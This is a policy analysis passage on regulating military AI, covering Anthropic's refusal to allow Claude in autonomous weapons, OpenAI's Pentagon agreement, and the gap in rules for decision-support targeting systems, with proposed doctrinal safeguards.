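Companies can set limits that governments have not. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that models like Claude were not yet reliable enough for this use, but allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Critics could object that no one elected Anthropic, and that a general may not want a supplier deciding what a weapon can do.

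Anthropic kept its terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer. In November, Mother Jones still listed Claude among the Pentagon's tools in the Iran war, but the Pentagon's statement that it has stopped using Anthropic's products is better evidence of whether it still uses Claude.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the break. Under the wording it published, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 generally requires a person to approve each target, this promise may rule out very little. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud. This is a more practical barrier, because a drone can't reach a data centre when its communications are jammed, but it doesn't keep a model out of the software that proposes targets to a headquarters.

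A supplier's refusal can delay an army while it finds a replacement, and it can draw public attention to a use that would otherwise have appeared only in a contract. It can do little more when several competitors offer similar models. With small drones, the supplier may not even know who the customer is, as Nvidia found when its computers turned up in Russian weapons.

### Why decision support largely escapes

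Nearly all the rules proposed for autonomous weapons apply only when no human is involved at the moment a target is selected. A system like Maven proposes targets to a person, so those rules don't cover it.

| Rule | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality, precautions | Bind the people who plan and launch the attack | Bind the people who plan and approve the attack |
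| Legal review under Article 36 | Required of the protocol's members | Disputed, because lawyers disagree on when such software is a "means or method of warfare" |
| CCW elements | Apply, but do not bind | Do not apply |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, with exemptions | Outside, unless the software is part of a weapon system |

In 2023 the United States launched a broader, voluntary declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support and recommends that states train users to resist automation bias. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI so far, exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

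Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argues for going further. A decision-support system may not count as an autonomous weapon because people oversee it, yet its use may lead to many more civilian deaths, and lawyers and diplomats who concentrate on autonomous weapons may overlook it. The school in Minab considerably strengthens this argument. The present line also gives armies a bad incentive, because they can keep a fast targeting system out of the stricter category by having someone click "approve".

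Oddly, the CCW draft would have states reduce automation bias in autonomous weapons, which may have no operator who could be biased. Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who receive a machine's advice, but the draft does not cover the tools that give them that advice.

Opponents of an extension also have serious arguments. "Decision support" could mean anything from Maven to a digital map or a spreadsheet of coordinates, and a rule that covered all of them would be either useless or too burdensome to follow. A person with legal duties already decides whether to strike after the software produces its output. Inspectors can examine a missile, but armies will not open their intelligence systems to them. The CCW talks took more than a decade to reach a non-binding text on autonomous weapons alone, and adding software that every modern headquarters uses would give a state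 that wanted to block the talks a strong excuse to do so.

These arguments are reasons to keep decision support out of the same protocol, but not to leave it unregulated. Several of the CCW's control measures have a clear equivalent for human-machine teams. Instead of limiting a weapon's engagements, an army could limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Instead of testing a weapon on a range, it could measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. It could also block any target that has been on file longer than a set time until someone has looked at a recent picture.

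Such rules would require fewer staff than armies might fear. About 14 people could review 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each, and a command that can launch that many strikes in a day can surely spare them. The rules don't need a treaty. They belong naturally in targeting doctrine, the manual staffs follow to run the targeting cycle, and the Pentagon could add them to the version it issued in April 2026 without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.
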